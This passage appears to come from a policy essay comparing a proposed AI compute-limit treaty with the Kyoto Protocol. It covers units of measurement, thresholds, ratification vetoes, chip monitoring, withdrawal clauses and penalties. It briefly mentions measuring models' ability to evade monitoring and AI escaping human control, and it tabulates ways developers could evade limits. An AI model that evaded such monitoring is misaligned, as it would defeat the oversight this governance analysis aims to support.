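But it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and can make it much more capable without improving its perplexity. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability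 tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game and expects a limit on it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that scores depend on the test text and on how the software splits it into pieces. A company could therefore make the same model look less advanced by changing the test.

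A perplexity limit might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, examined reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent). On these figures, the limit would roughly halve the speed of progress at best. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply to the leading companies' models, especially once a limit gave them a strong reason to work on the later stages of training.

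Two other units are meant to close these gaps. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting all the compute a company spends on improving capabilities. Anthropic would combine tests of what finished models can do with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

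| Unit | What inspectors would check | How a developer could get round the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips and how their owners use them | Use better algorithms and data |
| Perplexity | Predictions on an agreed text | Do more reinforcement learning, or change the test |
| Compute spent on capabilities | What each computing job was for | Label the work as safety or product development |
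| Tested capabilities | Results of dangerous-capability tests | Exploit gaps in the tests |

A limit on training compute looks like the best starting point for a treaty between rivals, because a foreign inspector can check chips without relying on a company's account of its own model. Capability tests could supplement the limit, but Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive.

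### Where to set the number

The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of ten thousand. Some would trigger audits and others a ban. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Their ban would cover training models like DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, but people could keep using the ones that already exist.

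High thresholds now look much weaker. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as a threshold for regulation since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A ban starting at 10^26 would not have restricted most of these models, much as Russia's cap was too far above its emissions to restrict them.

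A lower limit blocks more models but is harder to police, because breaking it takes fewer chips. Suppose one chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at low precision. In a 100-day training run, or 8.64 million seconds, it would perform 8.64 × 10^21 operations. The costs below use a 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip.

| Limit | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Cost of the chips |
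|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | About 11,600 | $360 million |
| 10^25 | About 1,160 | $36 million |
| 10^24 | About 116 | $3.6 million |

Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 such chips together outside monitored sites. Eight clusters of 16, each small enough to avoid monitoring, could still reach the 10^24 limit in 100 days if their owner could link them efficiently.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov also noted that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26.

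A ceiling on each training run would largely avoid one of Kyoto's problems, because it would be the same for everyone and governments would have no national allowances to fight over or sell.

The ceiling would need frequent revision, though. One proposal has members meet at least once a year to review it, and other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. Kyoto's second set of caps entered into force just over eight years after governments adopted it, because most parties had to accept the amendment. An AI treaty would have to let a small body change the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would give that power to an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. Other governments might hesitate to join a treaty if two countries could change its main term.

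### A percentage threshold and the American veto

A Kyoto-style treaty would take effect once states with a set share of the world's computing capacity had ratified it. By March 2025 estimates, the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in known large systems, China 15 and everyone else 10.

| Share required | Can the treaty start without the United States? | Can it start without China? |
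|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes, but only if China joins | Yes |
| 55% | No | Yes |
| 75% | No | Yes |
| 90% | No | No |

The United States has a veto at any threshold above 25 per cent, and China has one above 85 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 20 per cent removes the American veto, but if the United States then refused, the treaty could not take effect without China, just as Kyoto could not without Russia. With a threshold below 10 per cent, the treaty could take effect without either country, but it would then limit almost none of the world's frontier development.

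Kyoto's negotiators fixed their emissions table in advance. That would be harder for AI because companies keep their capacity secret and build quickly. If the treaty used current figures instead, a state could build its way to a veto. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent and China triples its capacity while the others stand still:

share without China before: 85 ÷ 100 = 85%

share without China after: 85 ÷ 130 = 65%

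The treaty could have taken effect without China before the expansion but not after it. A simpler rule is to name the states that must ratify. This openly gives each of them a veto, but the United States would have one under almost any useful percentage threshold.

### Catching a violation before the model exists

Kyoto's compliance checks took years, but a developer can train a model in months. Deducting any excess from a country's next limit would be little use if the model were already dangerous.

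Scher and colleagues would therefore start with the chips. Coalition members would locate existing ones through sales records, power use, intelligence work and inspections, and track new ones as they leave the factory. They would then gather the chips at monitored sites, where inspectors could tell whether an owner was running an existing model or training a new one. At first, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access, which could expose commercial and military secrets.

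Some researchers have proposed a system in which members hold digital keys to each other's AI hardware and can shut it down by withholding them. Finke does not count on such a system, and expects that without one, the main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation. Canada's experience suggests that this risk may not deter a government that has already decided to leave.

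### Leaving the treaty, and ending it

Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for judging its work complete and ending the whole treaty. They mainly set rules for how a single state could leave.

| Treaty | Notice required | States that left or ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
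| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | None |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997, not in Finke's survey) | One year, after three years as a party | Canada |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after its first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | None |

Several of the arms treaties let a state leave only if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. In practice the state judges this for itself, though others may dispute its judgment. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some governments still regard it as a member that is violating the treaty.

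Finke recommends that members of an AI treaty give four months' notice before leaving. He considers a country outside the treaty that was far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit. The country still has to build a data centre to house them, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If members had to wait longer than that to leave, the outsider could catch up while the treaty still restrained them. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

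The calculation assumes a limit high enough that reaching it takes a large data centre. Under the much lower limit that Scher and colleagues propose, an outsider might need only about a hundred chips and could put them in an existing building. Four months would then be too long by Finke's own reasoning. The notice period also does little to restrain a member that plans to leave. It could build its data centres while still in the treaty, give notice and start training as soon as its withdrawal took effect.

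Omitting an exit clause would make withdrawal unlawful in most cases, but a country could still withdraw. Finke would omit the clause only if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. The expiry date resembles Kyoto's weakest point, since Kyoto's first caps also expired on a fixed date and several countries declined new ones. Developers could also prepare for the date by stockpiling chips and delaying their largest training runs until after it.

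An open-ended treaty avoids that deadline but requires a much larger commitment from governments. A compromise would keep the limit in place until members agreed to change it, while letting individual states leave. No state could then escape the limit merely by blocking a renewal.

### Access to chips as reward and penalty

Scher and colleagues would block exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. They would also impose sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt an outsider's superintelligence project. Countries that joined would get access to AI computing for permitted uses.

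This penalty has an advantage over a general tariff because it directly restricts the activity that the treaty limits. Chip sellers would lose customers, but members would be safer if an outsider's project slowed down, which makes the threat more believable, as with Montreal's trade ban. The penalty should work best on smaller countries without an advanced chip industry. It works less well on a country that already has a stock of chips, because that country can keep using them.

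The United States and its allies have already used much of this power against China through export controls. They could still tighten the controls, or offer to lift them in return for China joining. But more chips would strengthen the rival that the controls are meant to hold back, so the offer makes sense only if the chips stay in monitored sites. The offer would also lose value as China made more of its own chips.

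Hardly anyone could use chip access against the United States. China does not make the chips that American developers depend on. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential machinery, so Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle cut off American companies. But both rely on the United States for their security, and ASML's machines contain American parts. China could restrict minerals that the chip industry needs, but that would invite retaliation and hurt Chinese manufacturers as well.

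The strongest tool for keeping states in a treaty therefore belongs mainly to the United States, the state most likely to refuse. It could help spread a treaty that the United States already supported, but it could not bring the United States in.

### Pledges, penalties or a conditional start

The lightest strategy starts with voluntary promises and national laws and postpones a treaty. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI's common limits would go further by requiring developers to hold back until they had shown adequate safeguards, but they would also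 be voluntary.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be good to start with binding American rules and expand them internationally. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to copy and fewer methods to steal. Domestic rules would also give a treaty a law to build on, which the United States lacked when it signed Kyoto. The objection is that governments might never move beyond domestic rules. Nearly every country has made a Paris pledge, but the pledges remain far short of the treaty's goals, and a company that fears losing its lead can drop a promise overnight.

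Scher and colleagues choose a binding treaty with penalties. They believe AI could cause human extinction, in which case a voluntary limit that most developers respect may not be enough. Penalties would also reassure members that outsiders were not overtaking them. Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge the plan's drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and some danger of authoritarian abuse. The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing first, because other states could not force either to join.

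A conditional treaty would bind nobody until named states, such as the United States and China, had all ratified it. Other governments could therefore ratify early without putting their companies at a disadvantage. The condition would also address the Senate's main complaint about Kyoto, since China would have to accept its limit at the same time as the United States. Scholefield and colleagues use "conditional" differently, to mean that the power to pause development depends on the level of risk.

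Barrett found that a threshold alone did little for Kyoto, because the remaining members still had reason to cut emissions after one state refused. The threat not to proceed without a named state is more believable in AI, because countries with a quarter of the world's capacity or less would gain little safety by limiting themselves while American companies carried on. But the condition lets a state refuse without penalty, and each named state can demand concessions for its signature, as Russia did twice. The treaty might also take years to enter into force and be written for a technology that is obsolete by then.

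Governments could combine these strategies. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their full agreement. As long as the American government opposes international regulation, only pledges and national laws can take effect soon. Other governments could still draft a conditional treaty now, with a limit that a technical body can update, so that they would not have to write one in a hurry after a crisis. Penalties on countries that stay out become useful once the United States and China have both joined.

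### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Emissions come from billions of cars, boilers, farms and factories, while only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Kyoto governments had to change how whole economies used energy, and Canada's government could not predict whether it would succeed. A government that wanted to stop a training run could order its AI developers not to start it. Victor's objection that states promise outcomes they do not control is therefore much weaker for AI. However, the same concentration gives a few wealthy companies a strong reason to lobby against the treaty.

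The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated enough that a few countries can keep them from most of the world. No group of countries could have stopped an outsider from burning its own coal. Enforcement is therefore more practical than it was under Kyoto, as long as frontier training needs so many of these chips.

Military value, however, could make a limit on AI more tempting to break than a carbon cap, because a country that secretly trained a more powerful model might gain an advantage over its rivals' armed forces, while one that secretly exceeded its carbon cap would only save some money. Arms control is a closer precedent here. Finke notes that governments accepted unusually intrusive nuclear inspections because they were convinced that nuclear war would be intolerable. Few governments have shown the same conviction about AI.

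Delay was also less of a problem for Kyoto. Its first commitment period began ten years after governments adopted the treaty, but the cars and power stations it covered had not changed much by then. AI developers replace their best models several times a year, so a limit on frontier AI would have to take effect sooner to fit the models it was written for.

The largest difference is what one refusal can do. Every country's emissions add to the same total, so the others still achieve something when one stays out. With AI, one developer might cause a catastrophe alone. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so:

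chance that at least one does: 1 − 0.9^3 = 27%

chance if a treaty stops two of them: 10%

Stopping two of the three still removes most of the risk in this example. But the benefit could be smaller if the third developer would eventually build the dangerous system the others gave up, because the treaty would then mainly delay it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without global enforcement, would probably gain a couple of years.
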